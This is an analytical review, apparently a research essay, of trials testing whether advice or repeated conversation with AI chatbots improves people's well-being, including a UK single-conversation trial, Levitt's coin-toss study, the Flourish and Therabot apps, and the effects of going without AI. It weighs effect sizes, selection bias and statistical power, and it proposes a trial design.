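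The advantage was larger in the hobby group, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. 山下 reports that the 2026 version also showed an increase among people who followed the advice, whether about a problem or a hobby.

The higher well-being of people who followed the AI's advice doesn't show that the advice worked for them. Part of the difference was there immediately after the conversation, before anyone had had time to act, so following the advice can't have caused that part. Perhaps some people had a better conversation, which both lifted their mood and made them more likely to follow the advice. Prior motivation to change could have had the same two effects. Luettgau and colleagues also point out that some people may have reported following the advice and feeling happier because they thought the study expected it.

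The advantage grew between the two measurements, by 0.06 in the advice group and 0.04 in the hobby group. This could be because following the advice did some good, or because people whose lives were going well had more energy to act on suggestions than those who fell ill or lost a job.

The gap of 0.11 between people who had followed the advice and those who hadn't also doesn't mean that the first group's well-being rose. The researchers write that well-being returned to roughly its starting level whether or not people had followed the advice, which seems hard to reconcile with a gap of that size. Suppose the average for the whole advice group was exactly back at its starting level. About 76% of the group had followed the advice, so they would have been about 0.03 above their starting level and the others about 0.08 below theirs. Most of the gap would then come from a decline among people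 who hadn't followed the advice.

### Why "no better than a hobby chat" is weaker than "no effect"

Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* says in a heading that the advice usually doesn't improve well-being, and below it describes all 2,302 participants as asking for advice. But about one in nine participants discussed a hobby instead, and the finding depends on comparing the others with this group.

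The trial estimated that discussing a problem with a chatbot left well-being 0.02 lower at follow-up than discussing a hobby did. The lasting effect compared with having no conversation depends on what the hobby chat did. If a hobby chat has no lasting effect, then discussing a problem has almost none either. But if a hobby chat raises well-being by 0.10, discussing a problem raises it by about 0.08, and if a hobby chat lowers it by 0.10, discussing a problem lowers it by about 0.12.

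Both groups' well-being returned to its starting level, but this doesn't show whether the conversations helped or harmed them, because nobody knows what their well-being would have been without a conversation. The conversations would have had a small benefit if people in the UK generally became a little less happy during July 2025, or done slight harm if people became a little happier.

To measure *A* directly, the researchers would have needed to assign some people to have no conversation. Other trials have included people who went without AI. In a French trial of 12,365 adults, half carried on with their normal lives instead of talking to a chatbot (Fortune, 2026). In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a day.

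Still, 20 minutes of talking about board games or gardening is unlikely to have changed people's well-being for weeks, so *H* is probably close to zero. If so, *A* is too, and the simple reading of the result is roughly right for the average person after one conversation. But that conclusion depends on a judgement about hobby chats that the trial did not test.

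## Why following the advice did not show up as greater well-being

About three-quarters of the advice group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, and their well-being improved relative to that of people who hadn't. Yet the advice group ended up no happier than the hobby group. Several explanations are possible, and more than one could be true.

### The hobby group followed advice too

Most people in both groups followed some advice, so comparing the groups only tests the effect of a modest difference in how many did. If following advice raises the well-being score equally in both groups, and the topic of the conversation has no other effect on it, then

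expected difference between the groups = effect of following × gap in the share who followed

In the 2025 version, people in the advice group who followed the advice ended up 0.11 higher in well-being than those who didn't. Even if following the advice caused all of that, the expected difference between the groups would be only 0.11 × 0.16, or about 0.02. The 2025 version reports both numbers but doesn't multiply them. Luettgau and colleagues report an interval of −0.07 to 0.04 for the difference between the groups. That includes both 0.02 and zero, so the trial doesn't show whether following the advice did some good or none.

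The 2026 version has a wider gap in following the advice, 19 to 24 points by 山下's figures. Multiplying that gap by the same 0.11, which still has to come from the 2025 version, gives an expected difference of 0.02 to 0.03. The 2026 version could still easily miss a difference of this size, because its interval extends about 0.03 either side of the estimate. The researchers would have needed nearly 60,000 people in the same nine conditions to have a 90% chance of detecting the 0.02 expected in the 2025 version.

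Dividing the ends of the interval by the 16-point gap shows that the trial is compatible with effects of following advice from −0.44 to 0.25 standard deviations. This range would be wider if it allowed for uncertainty in the gap itself. A gain of 0.25 standard deviations would be a substantial benefit from one conversation.

The assumption that following the advice helps equally in both groups may be wrong. In the hobby group, people who followed the advice were 0.17 ahead of those who didn't, compared with 0.11 in the other group. Using each group's own figure, the expected difference is 0.756 × 0.11 − 0.595 × 0.17, or about −0.02, which is what the researchers observed. This match means only that people who ignored the advice fared about equally in the two groups, and it doesn't confirm that following advice works.

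Dilution also can't explain why both groups ended up roughly where they started. If following the advice added 0.11 and 76% of the advice group followed it, the advice should have raised the group's average by about 0.08. The average could then have ended at its starting level only if it would have fallen by 0.08 in two or three weeks without the advice. That is possible, but people often report fewer bad feelings when they repeat a questionnaire, so a rise would be less surprising. The true effect of following the advice was therefore probably smaller than 0.11.

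Luettgau and colleagues consider another kind of dilution, that the average includes people who did not follow the advice. This matters much less, because they were only a quarter of the advice group. Including them would shrink an effect of 0.11 to 0.08.

### People who were ready to change

People who followed the advice may have done better because they were motivated to change, or because they believed they could do what they set out to do, which Luettgau and colleagues call self-efficacy.

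If this explains the advantage, it should appear whatever the advice was about, and before anyone has had time to act on it. Both were true in the trial. People who followed advice about hobbies also had the advantage, and three-quarters of it was present right after the conversation. In the group given life advice, nearly half was present at that point.

Subtracting that early part leaves a possible effect of about 0.06 in the advice group, which would lower the expected difference between the groups to 0.01. Selection could instead hide a benefit, for instance if people whose problems were getting worse were more likely to act, but the early advantage suggests this was not the main pattern.

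### Levitt's coin-toss experiment

To separate the effect of a change from the kind of person who makes it, researchers need to influence at random who makes the change. In *Heads or Tails* (2016), Levitt, an economist at the University of Chicago, did this with a coin toss. In January 2013 he opened a website for people struggling with a decision.

Visitors to the website picked a question, such as whether to quit their job or go on a diet. They rated their happiness from 1 to 10 and estimated how likely they were to make the change. The website then tossed a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making the change within two months, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least that long. Levitt surveyed people two months and six months later. About 30% named a friend or relative whom he could ask about the outcome. In a year, the site recorded 22,511 usable tosses.

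Two months after the coin toss, people who got heads were 25 percentage points more likely than those who got tails to report having made the change. For decisions that independent raters considered important, such as leaving a job or a partner, the gap was about 12 points. The coin's influence was similar in size to the 16-point gap in following advice between the UK trial's two groups.

Levitt estimated the effect of making a change by dividing the difference in happiness between heads and tails by the difference in how many people changed:

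effect of changing = (happiness after heads − happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

This is the same calculation that gave the range from −0.44 to 0.25 for the UK trial.

| Decisions | Effect of changing after two months | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| All | Close to zero | 0.48 points happier out of 10 |
| Important | Positive, but not distinguishable from zero | About one standard deviation happier |
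| Less important | Slightly negative, not distinguishable from zero | Slightly negative, not distinguishable from zero |

The two-month results show how misleading it can be to compare people who act with people who don't. People who had made a change were clearly happier than those who hadn't, but the coin-toss estimate was near zero. The difference between the two results was too large to put down to chance, so much of the apparent benefit came from differences between the people who made changes and those who didn't. The same could easily be true of the UK participants who followed the chatbot's advice.

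The six-month result is more encouraging but less reliable. Levitt recruited mostly through media connected with his Freakonomics books and podcast, so participants tended to be young, male, highly educated and willing to let a coin settle a dilemma. The study was also designed for people who were undecided. Quitting a job may be good for people who are torn about it but bad for people who are content with their jobs.

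Many participants also dropped out. Levitt received 13,935 completed surveys at two months and 8,159 at six. The friends' reports let him check whether those who replied were typical. Among people whose friend said they had followed the coin, about 86% had completed the two-month survey, compared with 80% of those whose friend said they hadn't.

This imbalance is small, but with a 12-point gap in the share who changed, Levitt's formula multiplies any difference in happiness by about eight, so a bias of 0.05 points becomes an apparent effect of 0.4. The formula also assumes that the coin affects happiness only through the decision. Someone who gets heads but stays in a bad job may feel guilty, which would make changing look less beneficial than it was. Levitt argues that strong bias in the happiness estimates is unlikely. The peer-reviewed version, *Heads or Tails* (2021), again finds that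 people whose toss favoured change were happier six months later, and also reports that they were more satisfied with their decisions.

The friends' reports also show that a "yes" can mean only that someone tried. When the question was whether to break a bad habit, more than 80% of people said they had done what the coin indicated. But friends reported that, of those who said they had tried to break the habit, only 21% had succeeded after two months and 24% after six. In the UK trial, someone who drank less for three days and then gave up would likewise count as having followed the advice.

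### Small steps and a short wait

The chatbots' advice may have been too minor to make people happier. In Levitt's experiment, only important decisions had a detectable effect on happiness. Changes like dyeing one's hair or improving one's posture did not, even though the estimates for less important decisions were fairly precise. Most of the advice in the UK trial was closer to these changes than to leaving a partner. If so, people who followed more consequential advice should have gained more, which the researchers could check by comparing changes in well-being by how much was at stake.

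The well-being score was sensitive enough to detect a small difference between the groups right after the conversation. People ranked in roughly the same order from one session to the next, but that doesn't show the score was too stable to respond, because everyone's score could rise by the same amount without changing the order.

A more serious problem is that the UK follow-up could have come months too early to show the benefits of the most valuable advice. Within two or three weeks, someone who took advice to look for another job might have sent off a few applications, and someone who took advice to see a doctor might still be waiting for an appointment. Levitt found a clear benefit only at six months, even though the coin had influenced only the changes that people made in the first two.

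Other benefits fade, so a later follow-up would miss them. In Levitt's experiment, going on a diet made people happier at two months but not detectably so at six. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a similar decline after a single session with a chatbot designed to change how people thought about a breakup. People who had the session were still doing better than the control group after a month, but by less than after a week.

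Over that month, scores on a questionnaire about distress fell by 9.8 points in the treatment group and 7.3 in the control group, a difference of 0.26 standard deviations. The one-month analysis was exploratory and only 173 people responded, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The researchers' statistical model estimates the benefit at 2.9 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 5.3.

Still, this is some evidence that one session with a chatbot can help for longer than the two or three weeks the UK trial covered. The breakup chatbot had advantages over the UK trial's chatbots. Its users all had the same kind of problem, its designers had built the session around that problem, and the questionnaire was about that problem instead of life in general.

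### Benefits that a well-being score can miss

People often ask for advice for reasons other than happiness. Someone with unexplained pain wants to know what is causing it, and someone in debt wants to pay it off. The advice may help them do this without making them noticeably happier, and may even make them less happy for a while. Giving up smoking and hearing a worrying diagnosis are both unpleasant, but can be well worth it.

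The trial's well-being score would barely rise if the advice helped someone with a single problem such as sleep, because only four of its 90 questions are about sleep. If all 90 questions tracked general well-being equally closely, a person who improved by half a standard deviation on the four sleep questions and no others would gain about 0.04 on the overall score. If one in ten people in the advice group improved this much, the group's average would rise by 0.004, far too little for the trial to detect.

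The researchers could test this explanation for some problems with data they already have. Everyone chose a topic and answered questions about it before being randomly assigned to discuss a problem or a hobby. Among people who had reported sleeping badly, the researchers could compare the later sleep scores of those who discussed a problem with the scores of those who discussed a hobby. They could make a similar comparison for pain using the questionnaire on physical symptoms. They have less data on problems such as a dispute with a sister or an unpaid debt, because they asked whether the advice had made people feel better, not whether it had solved the problem.

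The answers to that question are weak evidence against this explanation. If the advice had solved many people's problems, we would expect the advice group to say more often than the hobby group that it had made them feel better, but the two groups' ratings were about the same.

### Advice that people didn't need a chatbot for

The people in the hobby group had problems too, and they were free to deal with them after the conversation. If they took the same steps as the advice group, the two groups would end up equally happy, however well those steps worked.

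Many problems also improve by themselves. In the breakup trial, the control group's distress fell about three-quarters as much as the treatment group's. Without a control group, the researchers might have credited the chatbot with the whole improvement.

Much of what chatbots suggest is probably familiar. The University of Bath's *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (2025) reports that people, social media posts and AI chatbots all tend to recommend doing more, such as taking up yoga or keeping a journal, and rarely suggest stopping something harmful. The researchers, from Bath and the University of Hong Kong, warn that so many extra tasks can leave people feeling overwhelmed, which could cancel out some of the benefit of following the advice.

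The chatbots' advice may still have been as good as what people could have got elsewhere. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked AI advice above top-voted Reddit replies for both effectiveness and warmth. GPT-4o, the only model in the 2025 version of the UK trial, beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. But experts can prefer advice because it is sensible and kindly put, even if the person already knew it.

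Even good, well-known advice may do little for happiness. Folk and Dunn (2023) reviewed experiments on ways of becoming happier and found surprisingly little support for many widely recommended strategies. They included only preregistered experiments, in which the researchers had committed to an analysis plan before analysing the data. This prevents p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one appears to show an effect.

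Scientific American compares the benefits of the strategies that worked to those of a diet that takes off about four pounds. Folk and Dunn found no clear evidence for volunteering, meditation or random acts of kindness. In one preregistered study, participants spent four weeks being kind to others, being kind to themselves or listing what they had done each day, and kindness to others made no difference to their well-being. Folk and Dunn found no preregistered experiments on exercise or spending time in nature, so those strategies may work but had not yet been tested this way.

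In a second review, Folk and Dunn collected media stories about happiness and identified the five most common recommendations. What Works Wellbeing's *growing a stronger evidence base for happiness* lists these as expressing gratitude, being more sociable, exercising, practising mindfulness or meditation, and spending time in nature. Folk and Dunn found more than 500 studies of these strategies. Science Media Centre Spain's *Reactions* reports that they concluded the benefits were uncertain, because most of the research had too few participants to detect them reliably or lacked preregistration.

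Geoffrey Bird, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Oxford, told the Science Media Centre that preregistration doesn't turn a bad study into a good one, and that researchers can combine small studies to estimate an effect. This is a fair objection to dismissing the older research altogether, but combining studies doesn't remove the bias if many of them were p-hacked in the same direction.

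A chatbot trained on human writing is likely to recommend many of these strategies. If their benefits are small or absent, people could follow the advice conscientiously, whether it came from a chatbot or a friend, and still be no happier three weeks later.

### A trial that could separate the explanations

The most useful addition would be a group of people with similar problems who have no conversation until the study ends. This group would show whether either kind of conversation does any good, and it would make the trial much more sensitive. If following the advice adds 0.11 and 76% of the advice group follows it, the expected difference is about 0.08 from the no-conversation group, compared with 0.02 from the hobby group. Judging by how much scores varied in the 2025 version, a 90% chance of detecting the difference would take about 1,000 people in two equal groups with the no-conversation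 comparison, and about 23,000 with the hobby comparison. The advantage shrinks if many people without a chatbot take the same steps anyway, so the researchers would need to ask both groups about specific steps and verify some of the answers, for instance with a friend, as Levitt did.

Another group should discuss their problems with a human adviser for the same 20 minutes. If they do no better than the chatbot group, the reason is probably that any single conversation has a limited effect. If they do better, the problem is the chatbot's advice or manner. Including both trained counsellors and ordinary people as advisers would help, because a chatbot might match a friend's advice but not a professional's.

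To deal with selection, the researchers could borrow Levitt's approach and randomly choose half of the advice group to receive reminders about one step. The reminders would have to get many more people to take that step. If they raised the share who took it by 20 percentage points and taking it added 0.11, the researchers would need about 15,000 people in the advice group alone.

| Explanation | What the trial would find if it is right |
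|---|---|
| The hobby group also benefited from advice | Both chatbot groups end up happier than the no-conversation group |
| People who follow advice were going to feel better anyway | Reminders lead more people to act, but don't raise well-being |
| The follow-up came too early | The advice group pulls ahead only after several months |
| The advice served other ends | More people in the advice group solve their problem, without becoming happier |
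| People would have done the same anyway | The no-conversation group takes the same steps just as often |

Participants should answer the questionnaires after three weeks, two months and six months, so that the researchers can see both benefits that fade and benefits that take time to appear. Each time, they should also say whether the original problem is better. Keeping people for six months would be harder than for three weeks, so the researchers would probably need to pay well for every session. Levitt, who lost many of his participants, offered only exclusive podcast content.

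## What studies of longer use and purpose-built chatbots found

People in the UK trial had a single 20-minute conversation with a general-purpose chatbot. In several other trials, people talked to a chatbot regularly for weeks, and some of those trials used a chatbot designed to improve mental health.

### Four weeks of daily ChatGPT

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person a type of topic (personal, non-personal or free choice) and a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice). People averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the four weeks.

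By the end, participants were very slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. Every participant used a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

The comparison between topics is more like the UK trial's. People given personal topics ended up lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but only by 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4, or about 0.04 standard deviations. They were also slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Some of their topics were gentle, such as what they were most grateful for, so few of these conversations may have involved advice on a problem.

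Heavier users were lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. But participants chose how far to exceed the five-minute minimum. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose loneliness worsened during the month may have used ChatGPT more as a result.

People using either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people using text, though these advantages faded with heavy use. The researchers adjusted the comparisons between voice and text, and between topics, for time spent talking. Because the voices and topics affected how long people talked, adjusting for that time loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment provides.

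### Four weeks with a warm or a cold chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial of repeated use, run by the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The trial had 2,028 UK adults talk to Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Lennart Luettgau, the first author of the life-advice trial, also worked on this one.

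The researchers varied how much the chatbot tried to befriend people, using a steering vector instead of different prompts. A language model processes text by turning it into long lists of numbers called activations. The steering vector is a set of numbers that made the model warmer when the researchers added it to the activations. The model then joked more, claimed feelings and experiences of its own, and showed more interest in the user. Subtracting the vector made the model cold and formal. The researchers created five versions of the chatbot by adding or subtracting different amounts. Users could not change the model's manner by talking to it, although they sometimes can when the manner comes from a prompt.

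The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or UK policy debates, and gave only some of the chatbots access to the user's earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people talked to the chatbot once and answered the questionnaires again a month later.

People became more attached to warm versions of the chatbot than to cold ones. On scales from 0 to 100, people with a warm version felt 10 points more understood and 6 points sadder when conversations ended. Attachment was highest with a moderately warm version, and the warmest version put people off somewhat. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was a little over half as warm as the version that produced the most attachment.

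People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, while sadness at parting had grown. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the early stages of dependence, when people want something more but like it less. They put 23% of participants in this category, but that figure is hard to interpret. Sorting people by whether two ratings rose or fell would put about a quarter of them in each of the four categories even if the ratings changed at random. The comparison between chatbots is more informative. The researchers estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one.

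To avoid relying only on ratings, the researchers let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in the single-conversation study, which implies that about 28% did so there. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so other differences may have contributed.

### Whether a month of conversations improved well-being

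Kirk and colleagues scored emotional health from questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general well-being, and social health from questionnaires on loneliness and social contact. The chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference to either score. For emotional health, the estimated difference between warm and cold versions was zero, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. People with a warm chatbot felt better right after conversations, but this improvement shrank over the month.

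People who discussed personal topics had slightly worse emotional health afterwards than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.11). To check whether the personal conversations did harm, the researchers compared both groups with people who had talked to the chatbot only once. The personal group was no different from them, while the politics group was 0.09 standard deviations better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that people lost a chance to do something more beneficial but were not directly harmed. This comparison was not randomised. The interval printed for the 0.09 estimate, 0.08 to 0.25, is probably a mistake because the estimate should be in the middle.

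The separate single-conversation study nearly repeats the UK trial. A month after one conversation, people who had discussed something personal had about the same emotional and social health as those who had discussed politics. The lack of a lasting difference in the UK trial therefore doesn't seem to depend on its comparison group having discussed hobbies.

The month-long trial also parallels the UK trial's finding on advice-following, because its measure of reliance included acting on the chatbot's advice. People discussing personal topics scored 7 points higher on reliance than those discussing politics after one week, and 10 points higher after four weeks. Over the same period, their ratings of the chatbot's helpfulness fell relative to the politics group's. The gap in reliance may exist because policy debates offer little advice to act on, but that doesn't explain why it grew.

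Giving the chatbot a memory had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, so the small benefit of personalisation in the 2025 version of the UK trial seems less likely to be real. The result also fits the conclusion of Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind that repeated use mattered more than personalisation for several outcomes.

### Giving up AI for two weeks

None of these trials of repeated use had a group that went without AI, but the trial by Zhao and colleagues did. The researchers randomly assigned about half of their 625 participants, all regular ChatGPT users in the US, to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest to give them up for only a day. They enforced the break by blocking more than thirty popular assistants.

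People who gave up AI for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the others. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported. But the trial found no significant effect on their emotional state or broader well-being.

Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. People who had gone longer without AI also felt more competent, by 0.18 standard deviations. These later results are less certain, because only 442 of the 625 participants answered the final survey. Participants also knew what they had given up, and some may have expected to benefit from giving it up.

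Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations were relationships or personal reflection. The effect on loneliness therefore probably came from losing help with everyday tasks, not from losing a chatbot to confide in. In written answers, some participants said they asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked an AI. If this explains the effect, a chatbot can make people slightly lonelier without giving them bad advice.

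### An app designed to improve well-being

Flourish is a phone app built around a chatbot called Sunnie. Users record how they feel, talk to Sunnie, and get a short activity such as keeping a journal, going for a walk or paying someone a compliment. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish on 486 students at two US universities and a community college in autumn 2024. They randomly assigned the students to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to go on a waiting list.

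After six weeks, the app group reported more positive mood than the waiting-list group, by 0.33 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group past about 13 in every 100 others. The app group also did better on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and a broad measure of flourishing. The app had no detectable effect on negative mood, depression, anxiety or stress.

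These benefits are less certain than they appear. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the app did nothing, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. For all six measures that improved, the p-value for the overall trend was between 0.02 and 0.05. The researchers tested about a dozen outcomes, and none of the six would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests. Chance alone would usually produce fewer than six results this low, but the measures overlap, so a lucky result on one makes a lucky result on another more likely.

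Judging by the statistics in the paper, only about 350 of the 486 students answered the mood questions in the final week. If students who disliked the app were more likely to stop answering, the remaining app users would look happier than the full group of app users.

The lead author and one other author work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board. A third advises the company and owns shares in it. The other three, who ran recruitment and data collection, declared no conflicts of interest.

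The waiting list is the main reason this result is hard to compare with the UK trial's. Students knew whether they were getting an app meant to help them, and Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that feeling supported, or wanting to give the expected answer, could account for some of the benefit. In the UK trial, both groups talked with an attentive chatbot, so these effects would have largely cancelled out.

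### A chatbot for people with clinical symptoms

Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, in 2025. They recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Half used Therabot for an average of about six hours in total over four weeks, and the other half went on a waiting list.

Among people with depression, symptoms fell by about 6 points on a 27-point scale in the Therabot group and by about 3 points in the waiting-list group, a large difference of more than 0.8 standard deviations. People with anxiety also improved more with Therabot than on the waiting list.

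These participants had much more room to improve than those in the UK trial, who were members of the general public and often had mild problems. If someone is barely depressed, even excellent therapy can't lower their depression score by 6 points. The Therabot researchers also measured the symptoms the chatbot was supposed to treat, not just general well-being. But comparing Therabot with a waiting list raises the same doubt as in the Flourish trial, and Therabot's benefit for people with clinical symptoms doesn't show that a general chatbot would help them too.

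### Anthropic's study of its own users

*Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), Anthropic's study of people who use its chatbot, Claude, reports that users' well-being tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude.

*Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic surveyed 2,192 people in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers to their usage data. Participants rated their life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships. Just under 70% said their lives were going well or very well, close to the figure for the general public.

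The company also scored how deliberately people used AI and how well they could control their use. *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (袁心玥, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that people with higher scores did better on all four measures of well-being. The strongest correlation, with self-knowledge, was 0.36, so deliberate use accounts for about 13% of the variation in self-knowledge. Time spent, days active and number of conversations had no clear relationship with well-being.

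This doesn't mean using AI more deliberately would make someone happier. People who feel in control of their lives probably also feel in control of their AI use, and depression can make it harder to do anything deliberately. Age could contribute too, since older users were more deliberate and more positive about AI. The same people also gave both sets of answers, so anyone who tends to describe themselves favourably would score higher on both.

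Between the two surveys, participants' average rating of their own capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12. It was the only one of the four measures to fall significantly, and 袁心玥 reports that it fell about three times as far among people aged 18 to 24. This fits the trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which people felt more competent after giving up AI for two weeks. But Anthropic had no comparison group of people who didn't use AI, so something else could have made young people feel less capable that year. Fewer than 30% of the original participants took the second survey, and they may not have been typical.

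Anthropic benefits commercially if people believe heavy use of its product is harmless, so independent researchers should check that finding. The study also reported an unflattering result on capability, which is somewhat reassuring. But a survey of current users is likely to miss people who stopped using Claude because it wasn't good for them, and the company used Claude to score people's attitudes to AI from their interviews.

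### Companion chatbots and human conversation partners

Some people use chatbots for company more than for advice. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long experiment in which people talked to a companion chatbot every day. Their loneliness dropped after each session, and on four of the seven days it was significantly lower than in a control group that did not talk to the chatbot. But loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, so some of the improvement was not due to the chatbot. The researchers analysed only people who completed all seven days, which probably favoured those who enjoyed the sessions.

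Another experiment in the same paper compared a short session with a chatbot to a conversation with another person. Both reduced loneliness about equally, and more than watching YouTube videos did. The researchers measured loneliness right after the session, so this could be the same kind of short-lived improvement that people in the UK trial got from either conversation.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a longer trial with a more demanding comparison. Researchers randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games. They found no significant difference between the groups in social health or relationships. But with fewer than 100 people in each group, the trial could have missed a difference of several tenths of a standard deviation.

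The Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, published a poll in October 2026 of adults who had asked AI for personal or relationship advice. More than half found AI more helpful than their friends or family, according to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*. People who had found AI unhelpful may have given up on it early, and people with unsupportive friends may have been more likely to try it. Participants in the UK trial also tended to rate the advice well but had no lasting gain in well-being.

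*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), an overview of two years of work at the AI Security Institute, covers dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants. It reports that AI systems could outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. This supports the UK trial's finding that people readily act on what a chatbot suggests, but persuasive advice can still do little good.

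### How these results fit with the UK trial

| What people did | What the researchers compared it with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation about a problem (UK trial) | One conversation about a hobby | No detectable difference in well-being after two to three weeks |
| Four weeks of personal topics with Llama | Four weeks of politics with Llama | Emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower |
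| Four weeks of personal topics with ChatGPT | Four weeks of any topic with ChatGPT | Loneliness about 0.04 standard deviations higher |
| Three weeks of Replika | Three weeks of word games | No detectable difference in social health |
| Continued use of AI assistants, except for one day | Two weeks without AI assistants | Loneliness 0.10 standard deviations higher, no detectable difference in broader well-being |
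| Six weeks of Flourish | Waiting list | Positive mood 0.33 standard deviations higher, no detectable difference in depression or anxiety |
| Four weeks of Therabot | Waiting list | Depression symptoms clearly lower |

In the three trials that compared personal topics with other topics, people never did better talking to a general chatbot about themselves than talking to it about something else. The differences were tiny, and each could be due to chance. But if personal conversations had a substantial advantage that built up with practice, the four-week trials should have shown it. So the UK trial's result probably isn't just due to stopping after one conversation.

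The clear benefits came from purpose-built chatbots tested in trials with waiting lists, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the chatbots' design. The amount of use can't explain Flourish's benefit. Students spent roughly 5 to 20 minutes a week on the app, or at most two hours in total, which is no more than most people spent talking to the chatbots in the four-week trials.

If the lack of an alternative activity were the whole explanation, general chatbots should also look good when researchers compare them with no AI. They didn't in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, which is some evidence that design matters. The evidence isn't strong, because students who got Flourish had reason to expect that using AI would help them, while people who gave up ChatGPT may have expected to benefit from avoiding it.

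Design could also matter. Flourish repeatedly prompts people to do small things, many of them with other people, and then asks how they feel. A general chatbot gives advice when someone asks and usually doesn't check whether they took it. The breakup chatbot, another purpose-built system, also had a small benefit after a month.

A direct test would randomly assign people to a purpose-built chatbot or a general one, give both groups the same number of sessions, and tell both that the chatbot might help. It would need about 1,050 people to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, or fewer if the analysis adjusted for starting scores. That is about half as many as Kirk and colleagues recruited for their four-week trial.
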